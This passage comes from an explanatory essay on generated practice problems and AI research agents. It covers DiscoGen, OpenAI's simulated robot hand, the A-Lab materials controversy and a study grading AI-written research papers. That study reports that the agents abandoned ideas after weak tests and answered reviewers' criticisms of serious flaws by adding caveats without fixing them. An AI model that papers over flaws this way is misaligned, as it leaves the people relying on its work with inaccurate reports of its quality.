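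A second experiment tested whether variety helps. Another language model revised the agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The agent's rating on unseen datasets rose with the number of tasks, from 965 to 1,067 in familiar areas and from 983 to 1,024 in areas left out of the tuning, although the margins of error overlap for the left-out areas. The tasks were random, so the result supports variety but doesn't test an adaptive teacher. DiscoGen can specify billions of tasks with almost no computation, but running an agent's experiments on each one takes much more, and this study used 30.

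### From a simulator to a real robot

Robotics offers the best evidence that practice on generated problems can work in the physical world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation. The teacher began with a single value for each property of the simulator, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers. Whenever the learner did well at the edge of a property's range, the teacher widened that range.

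On the real hand, the best policy completed scrambles needing 15 turns in 60% of attempts and the hardest scrambles, needing 26, in 20%. A policy trained on manually set ranges usually failed within the first few moves, though it had also trained for less time. Each policy had only ten attempts, the cube contained sensors, and an ordinary program worked out which turns to make, so the policy only had to handle the cube. DrEureka's robot dog, which balanced on a yoga ball, is another example of transfer from simulation to a real robot.

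These results depend on physics that people already understand. Nobody knows the exact friction of a robot's fingers, but engineers can write down equations for friction and train across a range of values that probably includes the true one. If the simulator leaves out an effect, widening the ranges won't add it. The same applies to a learned world model if the effect is missing from its training recordings.

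This limit is more serious for science than for robotics. A simulator can reveal unexpected consequences of known laws, which is often valuable, but testing whether those laws are right requires real experiments.

### Automated laboratories

A robotic laboratory can run experiments, but it still needs a reliable test of success. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software planned the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified the products from X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They blamed errors in the automated reading of the X-ray patterns and predictions that did not account for disorder in the crystals, which led to known compounds being mistaken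 for new ones.

A teacher trained on such verdicts would learn to propose more of the materials that the program misidentifies. R-Zero's majority votes caused a similar problem, but researchers could check those labels with a stronger model in minutes, whereas checking the A-Lab's results required crystallographers.

### Agents that carry out research

Systems such as Sakana AI's *AI Scientist* choose their own research questions in machine learning, run the experiments and write the papers. Three papers from its second version went to a workshop at a major conference in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also erratic. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge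 the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers.

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

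The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had debugged the computers and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

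The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been biased. Two papers are also a very small sample. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the result.

In this study, trials were fairly cheap and the computers were easy to reset, but there was no automatic test of success. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide one, since an accurate judge of research could serve as a reward for training. But they can't tell whether their reviewers were accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Experts also took days to reach each verdict, whereas Lean gave Bailey and colleagues' learner more than 26,000 verdicts in every round on the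 target theorems alone.

### Practice problems and questions that matter

The agents in that study failed even though people had chosen the questions for them. Choosing a good research question is a different skill from choosing a good exercise, because an exercise only has to improve the learner, while a research question is useful if somebody needs the answer, even if the learner gains nothing from finding it.

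The two aims can favour different problems. Suppose a learner has a 50% chance of answering question A, whose answer is worth 1, and a 5% chance of answering question B, whose answer is worth 100. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Learnability, p(1 − p) | Expected value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Question B | 0.0475 | 5 |

A teacher choosing a practice task would pick A, while a scientist with only one attempt would pick B. Schmidhuber points out that an inventor of tasks can always pick an easy one, which is useful in training but can produce papers that nobody needs in research.

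People determined what counted as a valuable answer for every teacher in this section, through the Olympiad problems, the list of 3,323 theorems and DiscoGen's scores. Hughes and colleagues hope that language models have learned enough about what people find interesting to guide the search, but they warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

Clune would object to ranking questions by their value. Engineers who set out to heat food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. If nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful, a teacher that pursues only the questions it ranks as valuable will miss many of the steps that lead to useful discoveries. Bailey and colleagues' results are evidence against this view, because their teacher's theorems did not help with the target problems unless the teacher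 could see those problems. However, the targets were school and undergraduate problems that were mostly known to be solvable, and Clune accepts that aiming at a target works when the learner is already close to it.
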